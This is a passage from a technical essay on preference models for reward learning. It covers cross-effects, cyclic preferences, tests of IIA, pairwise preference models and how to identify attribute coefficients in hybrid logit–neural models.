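If a − b is at most 1, the last bracket is positive and the response with the higher V is always the more likely winner. The same holds for a deeper network if every layer meets the condition. It also holds for larger groups of responses, since each layer still has only the weights a and b. If a − b is larger, the ranking can reverse. For example, with a = 2 and b = 0, the better of two responses with positive utilities is always the less likely winner.

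An auditor who has checked a − b can tell from V which response the model prefers, but not how strongly. In the running example, a = 0 and b = 1 raise the probability of preferring answer A from 0.574 to 0.625. If b = −a, the network multiplies every utility difference by 1 − a, and the auditor could not distinguish that from scaling all the coefficients, whatever the data.

Improving a response can reduce its chance of winning. For example, when a = 3 and b = 2, which meet the condition, a response with utility 2 beats one with utility −2 with probability 0.881. Raising the better response's utility to 2.5 lowers that probability to 0.783. In a one-layer model, the stricter check that a ≤ 1 and b ≥ 0 rules this out.

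The version for unlabelled responses also cannot solve the red-bus/blue-bus problem, because it applies the same two weights to every response. It treats a reworded copy of answer A the same as a different answer with equal utility, so three responses with equal V's each get a choice probability of one third, even if one is a reworded copy of another.

When a is zero, each response affects only its rival, but we cannot detect this from pairwise comparisons. The gap W_A − W_B equals f(V_A) − f(V_B), where f(V) = V + ln(1 + exp(bV)), so a model with no cross-effects and the curved utility f would make the same predictions for every pair.

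### Curvature that looks like a cross-effect

The linear context logit, in which an attribute's weight shifts with the average attributes of the choice set, has the same problem. For one attribute with coefficient β and shift c, the average in a pair is half the sum, so the utility gap is

(β + c(x_A + x_B)/2)(x_A − x_B) = (βx_A + cx_A²/2) − (βx_B + cx_B²/2).

The right-hand side is a difference between two curved utilities, each computed from one response alone. Annotators' preference for length may weaken because the answers being compared are long on average, or because each extra word in an answer adds less than the last. Pairwise comparisons cannot distinguish these explanations, however many are collected. In the earlier length example, with a coefficient of 1 and a shift of −0.5, the equivalent curved utility is x − x²/4, which peaks at x = 2, or 200 words.

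Adding a third answer would distinguish the context logit from the curved utility. Answers of 100 and 300 words tie under both. If a 500-word answer is added, the average length rises to 300 words and the context logit's weight on length falls to −0.5 per 100 words. The 300-word answer then scores 1.0 lower than the 100-word one under the context logit, but the two still tie under the curved utility.

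With several attributes, part of the cross-effect survives in pairs. The context matrix A is the sum of a symmetric part S = (A + Aᵀ)/2 and an antisymmetric part K = (A − Aᵀ)/2, where Aᵀ is A with its rows and columns exchanged. Substituting these into the utility gap gives

f(x_A) − f(x_B) + x_AᵀKx_B, where f(x) = βᵀx + ½xᵀSx.

The function f contains curvature and ordinary interactions between a response's own attributes. Only the last term depends on both responses together. Suppose one unit of average agreement raises the weight on accuracy by 0.6, and one unit of average accuracy raises the weight on agreement by 0.2. In pairwise comparisons, these shifts appear as an ordinary interaction of 0.4 between accuracy and agreement, plus a cross-effect of 0.2. If both shifts were 0.4, there would be no cross-effect.

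Fitting a linear context logit to pairs still yields a full matrix A, but only because the model assumes that utility itself has no curvature or interactions. The voting-district judgements that Tomlinson and Benson analysed were all pairwise, so some of the context effects they found there may be ordinary curvature in utility.

The equivalence is convenient for someone building a reward model because f scores one response at a time. The auditor no longer has a single coefficient for length, but can report the slope of f with respect to length at 100, 200 or 300 words.

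### Three responses in a circle

The antisymmetric part can produce preferences that go round in a cycle. Take two attributes, formality and humour, measured from their averages, and suppose that β and S are zero. For two attributes K contains a single number k, and the utility gap is

k × (formality of A × humour of B − humour of A × formality of B).

Now place three responses 120 degrees apart on a circle and set k to 0.98.

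| Response | Formality | Humour | Beats, with probability 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | Response 2 |
| 2 | −0.5 | 0.87 | Response 3 |
| 3 | −0.5 | −0.87 | Response 1 |

*General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that cyclic preferences rule out any scalar utility, meaning a single number per response. If comparisons favor response 1 over response 2, response 2 over response 3, and response 3 over response 1, no set of scores can match all three.

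The cycle can also make an attribute that matters appear to have no effect. A plain logit fitted to equal numbers of the three comparisons gives formality and humour coefficients of zero. The auditor would report that annotators ignore both attributes, although the two determine the odds in every comparison.

### The triangle test and the third-option test

In pairwise comparisons, each response is judged against another, so its utility in isolation can't be observed. Suppose response A's utility is 0.3 higher than response B's when the two are shown together. Their utilities in isolation could be 1.0 and 0.7 with no cross-effects, or both could be 0.7, with A gaining 0.3 from being shown beside B. This is the two-option case of the identification problem that Zhang and colleagues describe for DeepHalo.

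An auditor can still test whether one score per response is enough. The triangle test adds the log-odds, ln(P/(1 − P)), from comparing A with B, B with C, and C with A. For any scalar reward, even a nonlinear one, the total is zero because each response's reward is added once and subtracted once. On the circle, each comparison has log-odds of 0.847, so the total is 2.54.

For two attributes, the total in a linear context logit equals 2k times the signed area of the triangle that the three responses form when plotted by their attributes. The sign depends on the direction of travel around the triangle. Moving the attributes' zero points does not change this area, so the meaning of k, unlike that of β, does not depend on a reference point.

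Preferences can fail the triangle test without forming a cycle. If A beats B and B beats C, each with probability 0.70, a scalar reward implies that A beats C with probability 0.84. An observed probability of 0.60 would fail the test even though A still beats C.

The third-option test checks whether the odds of choosing A over B change when annotators also see C. It can detect cross-effects that can't be seen in pairwise data, such as the effect of a 500-word answer on the choice between two shorter ones, but it requires new data in which annotators choose among three answers.

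Disagreement between annotators can make their comparisons fail both tests even if no annotator's preference between two responses depends on the other alternatives. If three annotators rank the responses ABC, BCA and CAB, a majority prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that, with at least three annotators, the probability of such a cycle approaches 1 as the number of responses grows. The proof assumes that annotators draw their rankings independently, either uniformly or from a Luce model, which is a logit for rankings.

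*A Revealed Preference Framework for AI Alignment* (Suleymanov, 2026) contains a result relevant to the third-option test. It models an AI agent that sometimes follows its user's utilities and sometimes its own, with a plain logit in each case. The mixture satisfies IIA only if the agent always follows the same utilities or the two sets imply the same choice probabilities. The same mathematics applies to two groups of annotators. Suppose half the annotators choose A over B 80% of the time and the other half do so 20% of the time, so the answers tie overall. Now add an answer C that each group likes exactly as much as A. In the pooled choices, A gets 31% and B gets 39%, so B now leads even though every annotator follows a plain logit.

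Stricter versions of both tests can exclude this explanation. A person with a fixed ranking can agree with at most two of the statements "A beats B", "B beats C" and "C beats A", so in a population of such people the three probabilities add up to at most 2. On the circle they add up to 2.1. In the third-option test, disagreement can change the odds between A and B when C is added, but it cannot raise A's own probability. The stricter tests miss weaker cross-effects, which an auditor can look for by giving the same annotator all the comparisons several times.

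### Evidence from judgements of responses

Most of the recent evidence concerns language models acting as judges. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) asked two OpenAI models to compare three language models' answers to each instruction in AlpacaEval, a varied set of requests. They showed each pair in both orders and averaged the results. GPT-4-Turbo's preferences formed cycles on 4% to 8% of instructions, most often when the three models were about equally good. GPT-3.5-Turbo's did so on 21% to 23%, close to the 25% expected from coin tosses, since two of the eight possible outcomes of three comparisons are cycles. GPT-3.5-Turbo probably couldn't tell the answers apart.

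Xu and colleagues also used a form of the triangle test, predicting each win rate from the log-odds of the other two comparisons. GPT-4-Turbo deviated least from these predictions when the models in both neighbouring pairs were far apart in quality. A bias towards one position on the page contributed to the cycles but did not explain all of them. When the researchers averaged GPT-4-Turbo's preferences over all the instructions, they found no cycles among 20 models. A scalar can therefore rank whole language models well even if it fails on some individual answers.

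Pooling may also explain some cycles in a single language model's choices. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (September 2026) treats repeated answers from one model as draws from several consistent orderings. Its mixture model recovers these orderings from pooled choices that look cyclic. An auditor who finds a cycle should therefore try a mixture of plain logits before adding cross-effects.

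*Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (October 2026) reports a preregistered third-option test of a model called Jev. The options are labels for short texts, such as the topic of a bank customer's question, so the results may not carry over to chatbot responses. Every kind of added option shifted the odds between the correct label and its main rival. A new label similar to the rival took probability from the rival and moved the log-odds towards the correct label by 0.099, as in the example of the red and blue buses. Adding a copy of an existing option changed Jev's top choice on 15% of the banking questions, compared with 5% to 6% for other additions. Among questions where the choice was already close, copies changed it on 31% and other additions on 14% to 16%. Some of the effect of copies may be vote-splitting, in which the original loses first place because it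 shares its probability with its duplicate.

Language-model judges may also weigh attributes differently when they compare responses than when they score one alone. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, made the losing response in each pair more assertive, wordier or more flattering. Four open models reversed their preference in about 35% of pairwise comparisons but in only 9% of cases when they scored each response separately from 1 to 7. The gap was nearly the same for all three changes.

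A cross-effect could explain this gap, but a coarse scoring scale could produce a similar one. On another set of responses, matched for quality, the models gave identical scores 85% to 93% of the time when rating responses separately, but declared a tie in only 2% to 7% of comparisons. A small, constant preference for assertive answers could reverse many close comparisons yet be too small to show up on a seven-point scale. A triangle test on the pairwise judgements would help distinguish the two explanations.

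There is much less direct evidence of cycles in people's preferences. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) cite the psychologist Amos Tversky's 1969 work on intransitive choice in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, but they test their model on cycles they constructed from a dataset of ratings. The case for modelling cycles in reward data rests more on the possibility that people have cyclic preferences than on measurements of how common these are.

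### Reward learning from larger groups

Some developers ask annotators to pick the best of several responses, which yields more information per question. *RLHF and IIA* shows how a reward model that assumes IIA can then learn the opposite of what most people prefer. Suppose 60% of people prefer informative answers and 40% prefer concise ones, and nobody cares which answer of their preferred kind they get. From two informative answers and one concise one, people choose each informative answer 30% of the time and the concise one 40% of the time. A logit fitted to these choices gives the concise answer a higher reward than either informative one, by ln(4/3), or 0.29. A logit fitted to choices between one answer of each kind would correctly give the informative answer the higher reward, by 0.41.

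The researchers reproduced the reversal with a neural reward model and the question "Did Oppenheimer win a Nobel Prize?" GPT-4 stood in for the annotators and chose GPT-4's informative answers over GPT-3.5's concise ones about 70% of the time. A reward model trained on pairs picked the preferred answer in about 70% of test cases. When each training question had three informative answers and one concise answer, accuracy fell below 50% because the informative answers split their share of the choices. Each won about 23%, while the concise answer won 30%. The reported results cover only one prompt.

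*RLHF and IIA* suggests converting each choice into several pairs, but warns that this may have its own flaws. In the 60–40 example, pairing the chosen answer with each rejected one does not help. Over ten questions, the six people who prefer informative answers produce six wins for informative over concise, and the other four produce eight wins for concise over informative, so the concise answer still wins 57% of the mixed pairs. Complete rankings would solve the problem, because each person in the majority would then rank both informative answers above the concise one, and the informative answers would win 60% of the mixed pairs.

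Some training methods can fail even with pairwise comparisons. Inclusive learning, which aims to reproduce the range of preferences in a population, treats the log-probability that a language model gives a message as that message's reward. Suppose there are ten ways to write the answer that 60% of people prefer and a hundred ways to write the other answer. Matching the pairwise odds makes each preferred message 1.5 times as likely as each of the others. But there are ten times as many of the others, so the language model gives the preferred answer only 13% of the time.

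### Dropping the cross-effect

During training, a reward model usually has to score one response on its own. The simplest way to get such a score is to fit a model with cross-effects and then discard them. For the one-layer ResLogit with a − b at most 1, training on V alone keeps the ranking within every pair, and the coefficients in V are then the complete reward.

The spacing between rewards does change, and training depends on that spacing. If a = −1 and b = 1, the network doubles every utility difference, so removing the network halves the rewards. This has the same effect as doubling the penalty that keeps the language model near its starting point.

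For a linear context logit fitted to pairs, discarding all of A would remove real curvature and interactions. A developer can instead keep f, which scores a single response, and drop only the term with K. If the totals in the triangle test are close to zero, K contributes little and f describes the preferences well. If they are large, f will rank some pairs differently from the comparisons used to fit it.

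*ELSPR* (2025) treats cycles in a language-model judge's preferences as faults to remove from the judge's training data. This is sensible when the cycles come from position bias or from a judge that can't tell the answers apart. But if they come from disagreement between groups of people, removing them may erase one group's preferences, and an auditor who sees only the cleaned data will not know.

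### Averaging over reference responses

A developer can instead define a response's reward as its average lead over a set of reference responses. In the linear context logit, averaging turns the cross-effect into an ordinary linear term:

R(x) = f(x) + xᵀKm + constant,

where m contains the average attributes of the references. The coefficients become β + Km. Suppose accuracy has a coefficient of 1.0, agreement has 0.5, and K is the cross-effect of 0.2 from the earlier example. If the references become one unit more agreeable on average, the coefficient on accuracy rises to 1.2 and the trade-off ratio of agreement to accuracy falls from 0.5 to 0.42 (leaving aside the interaction in f). The auditor can still report coefficients but must name the reference set.

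The circle shows how much the choice can matter.

| Reference responses | Reward of 1 | Reward of 2 | Reward of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal numbers of all three | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only response 1 | 0 | −0.85 | 0.85 |
| Only response 2 | 0.85 | 0 | −0.85 |

If the references come from the language model in training, the response that earns the most reward changes as the model learns. A model that mostly writes response 2 learns to write response 1, and then response 3 earns the most. A fixed reference set prevents this cycle, but the response that earns the most then depends on which set the developer chose.

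Ordinary reward learning already averages in this way implicitly. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) builds on an earlier result that a regularised Bradley–Terry fit ranks responses by their average win rate against all the others in the dataset. This ranking can depend on which responses the developer included if preferences are mixed, but not if they come from a single logit.

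Suppose A beats B 60% of the time and C 55% of the time, while B beats C 80% of the time. Counting a comparison of each response with itself as 50%, as Procaccia and colleagues do, gives these averages:

| Dataset | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 55.0% | 56.7% | 38.3% |
| A, a copy of A, B and C | 53.8% | 52.5% | 40.0% |

B has the highest reward, but adding a copy of A to the set of responses gives A the highest reward, even though no annotator has changed their mind. If A is the more agreeable response, an auditor could find that the sign of agreement's effect on reward depends on whether the set contains duplicates.

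Procaccia and colleagues prove that the standard fit is not robust to near-copies, and propose giving less weight to responses that resemble others. A response's weight is the share of the space of possible responses that lies closer to it than to any other response in the dataset, so near-copies split one response's weight between them. They tested this on descriptions of Paris, using a language model to simulate annotators who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. Adding near-copies changed the topic with the highest reward from romance to art under the standard fit, but barely affected the weighted fit.

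The weighting relies on a measure of distance between texts, and the proof assumes many comparisons for every pair, but a response in a real dataset often appears only once. The weighting also doesn't recover the average of people's rewards. Procaccia and colleagues prove that no method can recover this average for every population, even with two annotators, two responses and unlimited data, because the pooled comparisons give only one win rate, which isn't enough to determine each person's reward gap.

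### Keeping the cross-effect in a pairwise model

The remaining option is to stop giving each response a single score. A language model can process two responses together and predict the winner, but comparing every pair among 100 responses takes 4,950 judgements, and the prediction may depend on which response comes first. The general preference model of Zhang and colleagues avoids both problems. It processes each response once, turns it into a list of numbers, and scores each pair with an antisymmetric formula like x_AᵀKx_B, so swapping the responses changes only the sign of the result.

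With enough dimensions, the formula can represent any pattern of pairwise preferences, including those a scalar reward produces. On the constructed cycles, it predicted every comparison correctly, while Bradley–Terry predicted 50% to 63%. A scalar reward could score at most about 67%, because any fixed ranking gets at least one comparison in a three-way cycle wrong. Zhang and colleagues liken Bradley–Terry's performance to random guessing, but its scores should be judged against that limit.

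The benefit on ordinary data is less certain. On RewardBench, which pairs a better response with a worse one, the best general preference models beat Bradley–Terry by 7.4 percentage points with a 2-billion-parameter language model and by 1.3 with an 8-billion-parameter one. Separate pairs contain no cycles, so the gain must come from something else, such as a more flexible score. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) found almost no advantage on the later RewardBench 2. It also tested a hybrid that adds an antisymmetric term to an ordinary reward difference. The table shows average accuracy, using the better of two sizes for each model with an antisymmetric term.

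| Preference model | Gemma 2B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 55.9% | 70.1% |
| General preference model | 56.4% | 70.1% |
| Reward plus antisymmetric term | 57.6% | 71.0% |

The hybrid can also represent a cycle of three responses with a fourth that beats them all. A two-dimensional general preference model can't, because it places responses on a circle, where each beats only those within the next half-turn. The three responses in the cycle surround the centre, so no position on the circle beats all of them. The hybrid makes the fourth response beat the other three by giving it a high ordinary reward.

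A pairwise model still needs reference responses. To train a language model, Zhang and colleagues score each response against others sampled for the same prompt and average the results. After three rounds with the 8-billion-parameter preference model, responses averaged 3,249 tokens, compared with 1,969 when a Bradley–Terry model supplied the scores. The longer responses had a higher win rate against GPT-4-Turbo (41.5% versus 38.6%), but a lower one after adjusting for length (39.0% versus 40.4%). An auditor would want to know how strongly the preference model rewards length, but the model's unnamed dimensions don't show this.

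The hybrid combines an ordinary reward with an antisymmetric term. It seems easier to audit because an auditor could examine the ordinary reward separately, but the split between the two terms is unique only if the antisymmetric term averages to zero over rivals. Huang and colleagues meet this condition in theory by assuming that the embeddings have a mean of zero. In one trained model, with two-dimensional embeddings of length 1, the mean was about (0.13, −0.51), and they acknowledge that the antisymmetric term may contain some of the ordinary ranking.

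The algebra shows where that ranking goes. Write each embedding v as m + u, where m is the mean, and call the antisymmetric matrix K again. Then

v_AᵀKv_B = u_AᵀKu_B + (u_AᵀKm − u_BᵀKm).

The bracketed term is a difference between two single-response scores, so it belongs in the reward. An auditor who reads only the reward term would miss it and could report the wrong sign for an attribute. Subtracting the mean embedding and moving the bracketed term into the reward corrects the split between the reward and the cross-effects without changing any prediction, but the result still depends on which responses were used to compute the mean.

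## Keeping the network from learning the named attributes

When a linear part and a neural network can both respond to an attribute, the data determine their sum but not how much of the attribute's effect belongs to each. The simplest remedy is to give the network only inputs that the linear part lacks. This works well for tables of attributes, but a network that takes the whole response as input can compute most named attributes from the text. Most other remedies give a unique coefficient, but it may not measure the effect of changing the attribute.

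### Separate inputs

Sifringer and colleagues call their hybrid the Learning Multinomial Logit (L-MNL). It gives option i the utility

Uᵢ = β₁xᵢ₁ + β₂xᵢ₂ + … + rᵢ(q) + εᵢ,

where r is a neural network and q is a list of attributes that do not appear among the x's. Raising one of the x's leaves the network's output unchanged, so its coefficient is its total effect on the option's own utility. The network receives the attributes in q for every option at once, so it can learn cross-effects as well as curvature and interactions, whereas ResLogit's network sees only V.

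They tested the model on simulated choices between two options. The true utility had coefficients of −1 on attribute p and 0.5 on attribute a, plus the product of two other attributes, which represented an interaction the analyst had failed to discover. Each of 100 runs used 1,000 choices for fitting and 200 for testing. The L-MNL's network received only the two interacting attributes. Another hybrid model used all five attributes in both the linear part and the network. The table shows the average errors as percentages of the true values.

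| Model | Error in p | Error in a | Error in their ratio | Test log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit with the true interaction | 6% | 14% | 11% | −94 |
| Plain logit | 27% | 27% | 16% | −123 |
| Hybrid, separate inputs (L-MNL) | 7% | 15% | 11% | −97 |
| Hybrid, shared inputs | 60% | 74% | 460% | −108 |

Even the correct logit has errors of 6% to 14%, because 1,000 noisy choices contain limited information, so the L-MNL's errors are close to the minimum. With shared inputs, the network learned part of the effects of p and a. The ratio was the least accurate estimate, probably because the coefficient in its denominator was close to zero in some runs. The shared model's standard errors did not reveal the problem, and tests of individual coefficients based on them rejected the true value about three quarters of the time.

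The errors in the plain logit's coefficients are about as large as we would expect from omitting the interaction. The omitted product adds about 2.4 to an error variance of 3.29, which should shrink every coefficient by 24% and leave their ratios unchanged. An auditor who wanted only the trade-off ratio would have estimated it far more accurately with this misspecified logit than with the shared-input hybrid.

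Sifringer and colleagues also varied the size of the network. The coefficients were stable with 10 to 100 hidden units. Smaller networks missed some of the interaction, and much larger ones overfitted the training choices, which distorted the coefficients too.

Attributes in separate columns can still be correlated. When Sifringer and colleagues correlated one of the network's inputs with p, the L-MNL was about as accurate as the correct logit up to a correlation of 0.4, and more accurate than a plain logit up to 0.8. A correlated input can even improve a coefficient estimate. In another simulation, the plain logit left out an attribute that made up part of p, and this omission biased the ratio of p's coefficient to a's. Giving the omitted attribute to the network restored the ratio to its true value of −2.

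### The value of time on Swissmetro

Sifringer and colleagues then used a 1998 survey in which Swiss travellers chose between the car, the train and Swissmetro, a proposed underground magnetic train. They report that the value of time rises from 0.52 in a plain logit to 0.94 in an L-MNL whose linear part contains only time, cost and frequency of service. But their coefficients show that these figures are the cost coefficient divided by the time coefficient. The value of time is usually the inverse, which falls from 1.93 to 1.06 Swiss francs a minute. Either way, the ratio changes by a factor of 1.8.

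The true ratio can't be determined from the survey. Two more flexible conventional models gave ratios between those of the plain logit and the L-MNL, which gives some support to the L-MNL. Sifringer and colleagues simulated choices using real Swissmetro attributes, and built strong non-linear effects and a cost-to-time ratio of 2 into those choices. Two plain logits estimated the ratio at 2.50 and 2.81, and the L-MNL estimated it at 1.96. A plain logit can therefore get a ratio badly wrong when it omits strong non-linear effects, but the simulation doesn't establish that real travellers' choices involve such effects.

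Another L-MNL kept all the plain logit's attributes in the linear part and gave the network the survey attributes that the plain logit had not used. The coefficient on luggage was −0.114 in the plain logit and 0.116 in the L-MNL, and both estimates were statistically significant. The coefficient on holding an annual pass fell from 1.54 to 0.21 and was no longer significant. Sifringer and colleagues suggest that the plain logit's estimates were biased, and they rule out strong correlations between the two sets of inputs as the cause. But the network received the traveller's ticket type as a numerical code. It could use that code to identify who has an annual pass even if the code and pass ownership have only a weak linear correlation, so checking correlations may not be enough.

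### A picture that contains the table

Sifringer and Alahi (2023), in *Images in Discrete Choice Modeling*, tested what happens when separate inputs contain the same information. They used the Moral Machine, an online experiment in which people decide whom a car with failed brakes should hit. They took the table of characters in each group from 40,000 dilemmas with pedestrians on both sides, and redrew every scene as a picture. The model's linear part received the table, and an image network received the picture.

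The error in the coefficients was measured by dividing each one by the coefficient for a girl and adding up how far these ratios were from those of a plain logit fitted to the complete table. Adding the picture produced a summed error of 2.62, even though the picture contained no information that was missing from the table.

They then deleted men from the table but left them in the picture, to simulate a case where the picture shows something the analyst failed to record. Ideally, the network would learn only about the men.

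| Model | Accuracy | Summed ratio error |
|---|---|---|
| Plain logit, complete table | 78.1% | 0 (the reference) |
| Plain logit, men missing from the table | 77.0% | 4.25 |
| Hybrid with the full picture | 79.4% | 2.87 |
| Hybrid with a leftover term | 79.3% | 3.40 |
| Hybrid with separated features | 79.2% | 2.58 |
| Hybrid, other characters behind black boxes | 78.2% | 0.41 |
| Hybrid, other characters painted out | 78.3% | 0.18 |

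The full picture corrected part of the bias from the missing men but added new bias. The ratio for criminals was 0.15 in the reference model and −0.21 with the full picture, so an auditor would have reported the wrong sign.

Two changes to the architecture did not solve the problem. In the "leftover term" model, the network learned to predict the table from the picture and passed only an additional term to the utility. The "separated features" model drew on variational autoencoders, networks that can learn to store independent features in separate numbers. It used some of these numbers to reconstruct the table and passed the rest to the utility. Both models still used information about the tabulated characters because it improved their predictions of people's choices.

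Removing the tabulated characters from the picture worked much better. Covering them with black boxes left some error, probably because the boxes themselves disturbed the network. Painting the background over the characters removed nearly all the error. The error shrank as the masks covered more of each character.

The reference ratios come from a plain logit and may not be the true ones. With the complete table, the hybrid was 1.3 percentage points more accurate than that logit, and some of its 2.62 "error" may reflect real interactions between characters. But painting out the characters brought the ratios within an average of 0.01 of the reference, which suggests the duplicated information caused most of the differences.

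### A response that contains its attributes

A reward model that reads the full text has the same problem as the image network. The text determines the word count exactly, and with the prompt it also shows whether the response agrees with the user. Suppose the linear part contains length L with a coefficient β, and r is the network's output. For any number c,

βL + r(text) = (β + c)L + (r(text) − cL).

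The network can compute L, so it can also compute the expression in the last bracket. Each response gets the same score under both versions, so no amount of data can determine β. The text and the word count are separate inputs in L-MNL's terms, but the network can still respond to length.

Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding Foundation Model Predictions in Discrete-Choice Models with Structural Guarantees*, prove a version of this result for travel cost. If the cost can be worked out from the network's inputs, a range of cost coefficients fits equally well, and the one an optimiser finds depends on its starting point.

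Removing the named attributes from a response is much harder than painting over a character. A program can strip bullet points and bold type, but length, accuracy and agreement are properties of the whole response. Rewriting every response to the same length would also change its level of detail, and perhaps its accuracy.

Giving the network only the prompt would avoid the overlap, but its output would be the same for both responses and cancel out. The network could instead receive scores for attributes outside the linear part, as in L-MNL, but it would miss whatever those scores leave out. A reward model that benefits from reading the full text therefore can't keep most named attributes out of the network's input.

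### One reward, several length coefficients

Suppose annotators care only about a response's quality, which nobody has named or scored. Length and quality are measured as differences between two responses, each scaled to a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.6. Each unit of quality adds 2 to utility. The linear part contains only length, while the network takes the full text as input and can detect quality.

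Padding a response without changing its quality does not change its utility, so the direct effect of length (its total effect with everything else about the response held fixed) is zero. But each extra unit of length comes with 0.6 extra units of quality on average, and each unit of quality adds 2 units of utility. The projection of utility on length, which is the slope of the best straight-line prediction, is therefore 2 × 0.6 = 1.2.

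| Method | Coefficient on length | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Joint fit with no restrictions | Any number | None |
| Network receives only quality | 0 | Direct effect |
| Orthogonalisation | 1.2 | Projection |
| Linear part fitted first | About 0.9 | Shrunken projection |
| Penalty on the network's output | Between 0.9 and 1.2 | Projection, partly shrunken |
| Coefficient constrained to be positive | Any positive number | Only the sign, which the developer chose |
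| Double machine learning, quality held constant | 0 | Direct effect |

Removing content at the source can give either answer, depending on what is removed. If an editor could delete the length of a response and leave its quality intact, the coefficient would be 0. If the editor deleted everything that helps predict length, the network would receive only the part of quality unrelated to length, and the coefficient would be 1.2. In the Moral Machine pictures, painting out the other characters left the men fully visible, so the method recovered direct effects.

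### Orthogonalisation

Orthogonalisation assigns to the linear part everything that a linear function of the named attributes can explain. In *Semi-Structured Deep Distributional Regression*, Rügamer, Kolb and Klein (2021) do this at each training step by subtracting the part of the network's last-layer features that the named attributes predict linearly. They prove that this makes the linear part unique.

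Rügamer (2023), in *A New PHO-rmula for Improved Performance of Semi-Structured Networks*, points out several drawbacks of orthogonalising during training. Networks train on small batches, and if a batch has fewer examples than named attributes, the subtraction removes the network's entire contribution. With the 89 behaviours in Gaebler and colleagues' linear reward and batches of 64 comparisons, the neural term would always be zero. The subtraction also makes an example's prediction depend on the other examples in its batch, until someone switches the subtraction off after training.

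Rügamer therefore trains the hybrid without restrictions and orthogonalises it afterwards. Suppose training on the length example ends with a coefficient of −3 and a network that computes 2 × quality + 3 × length.

1. Regress the network's output on length across the dataset. The slope is 2 × 0.6 + 3 = 4.2.
2. Add the slope to the coefficient, which becomes −3 + 4.2 = 1.2.
3. Subtract 4.2 × length from the network's output, which becomes 2 × quality − 1.2 × length.

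The predictions do not change, and any other starting split would also end at 1.2. In Rügamer's simulations, hybrids without orthogonalisation usually had errors in their coefficients larger than the average size of the true coefficients, while orthogonalised hybrids recovered them well. On some real data, orthogonalising after training also predicted better than orthogonalising during training. On the Airfoil benchmark, the mean squared error was between 6 and 14 for the first method and at least 113 for the second.

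The new network output is uncorrelated with length but still depends on it. At a fixed quality, each additional unit of length lowers the output by 1.2, which exactly cancels the length coefficient of 1.2. Padding therefore has no effect on the reward, but an auditor who read the coefficient as a total effect would conclude that padding raises it.

Other audit claims can fail in the same way. If each unit of length instead lowered utility by 0.5 directly, orthogonalisation would give a coefficient of 1.2 − 0.5 = 0.7, which has the wrong sign. If the direct effect were −1.2, the coefficient would be zero, and the auditor would report that length doesn't matter. Like a main effect in the functional ANOVA, the coefficient also depends on the responses. If the correlation between length and quality were only 0.2, the original reward model would get a length coefficient of 0.4.

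A projection is still useful when, for example, a developer uses the reward model to pick the best of several existing responses. The model will tend to pick longer ones, as the positive coefficient suggests. But during training, a language model can learn to write longer responses without making them better, so the auditor needs the direct effect of length.

Simulations may not reveal the difference between the projection and the direct effect. Rügamer and colleagues drew the ten attributes in their 2021 simulation independently, and the only effect left for the network was the product of all ten. That product is uncorrelated with any single attribute, so the projection and the direct effect are the same. To reveal a difference, a test with a planted coefficient needs an unnamed attribute correlated with a named one.

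The linear part of an orthogonalised hybrid also gives an auditor no new information. Orthogonalisation projects the network's output onto the named attributes and adds the resulting coefficients to the original ones, so the final coefficients are those of the whole utility's projection. An auditor could get the same coefficients by regressing reward differences on differences in the named attributes, using any reward model that makes the same predictions.

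Software can miss the overlap between the named attributes and the network's input. The package described in *deepregression* (Rügamer, Kolb and colleagues, 2021) adds the orthogonalisation step automatically when the linear part and the network share input columns. A word count and a response's text are different columns, so the package would not add the step automatically for them. In the paper's model of Airbnb prices in Munich, the structured part includes the number of bedrooms, while separate networks process the photographs and the written description. The package also does not automatically orthogonalise these networks, even though the description may well mention the number of bedrooms.

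### Fitting the linear part first

Wang and colleagues avoid joint training by first fitting a plain logit and freezing its coefficients. They then train a small network to improve the predictions, using choice probabilities from a tabular foundation model, a large pretrained network that makes predictions from tables of data.

This raised accuracy over the plain logit on people absent from the training data, by 5.7 to 6.8 percentage points on Swissmetro, 1.5 on London trips and 3.3 to 3.6 on choices between wearable devices. When the same Swissmetro respondents appeared in both training and test data, the improvement was 11 to 13 points. Sifringer and colleagues split their Swissmetro data by observation, so some of the L-MNL's better fit there may also come from having the same respondents in both sets.

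Joint training shrank the cost coefficient by a factor of 2.8 to 4.3 on the two transport datasets and roughly doubled it on the wearables data. On Swissmetro, the value of time fell from 92 francs an hour to between 66 and 74. Fitting the logit first prevents these changes, but any errors in the logit remain in the coefficients. In the length example, leaving out quality biases the coefficient on length to 1.2, and the extra error variance of 2.56 shrinks it to about 0.9.

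Sifringer and colleagues tried fitting the linear part first in a simulation with separate inputs and recommend against it. It gave the same coefficients as a plain logit and a test log-likelihood of −942. Joint training reached −721 and recovered the true coefficients almost exactly. Joint training suits separate inputs because it can correct the bias from omitted attributes. When the inputs overlap, a joint fit has no unique solution, so fitting the logit first is more suitable because it at least gives a reproducible one.

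Wang and colleagues prove that their method keeps the logit's trade-off ratios exactly, but only while the network's input stays fixed, which means that raising a price must not change the foundation model's prediction. When they updated that prediction as well, the median change in the value of time ranged from 10% to 38%, depending on the model and mode of travel. In London, most refits then predicted that people would drive more if driving cost more.

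When a reward model reads the full text, making a response longer also changes the network's input, and so generally its output. The guarantee would therefore cover a change in length with the text held fixed, which no language model can make.

### Penalties and sign constraints

Another way to limit a network is to penalise the size of its output during training. In the length example, a hybrid that predicts perfectly with a length coefficient of β needs a network output of 2 × quality − β × length. The variance of that output is

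4 − 2.4β + β²,

which is smallest at β = 1.2. Among all the splits that fit equally well, a light penalty therefore selects the projection, just as orthogonalisation does. A heavy penalty suppresses the network almost entirely and leaves the plain logit's 0.9. Neither gives the direct effect. Penalising the network's weights instead of its output has a less predictable result, because it depends on which functions the architecture can compute with small weights.

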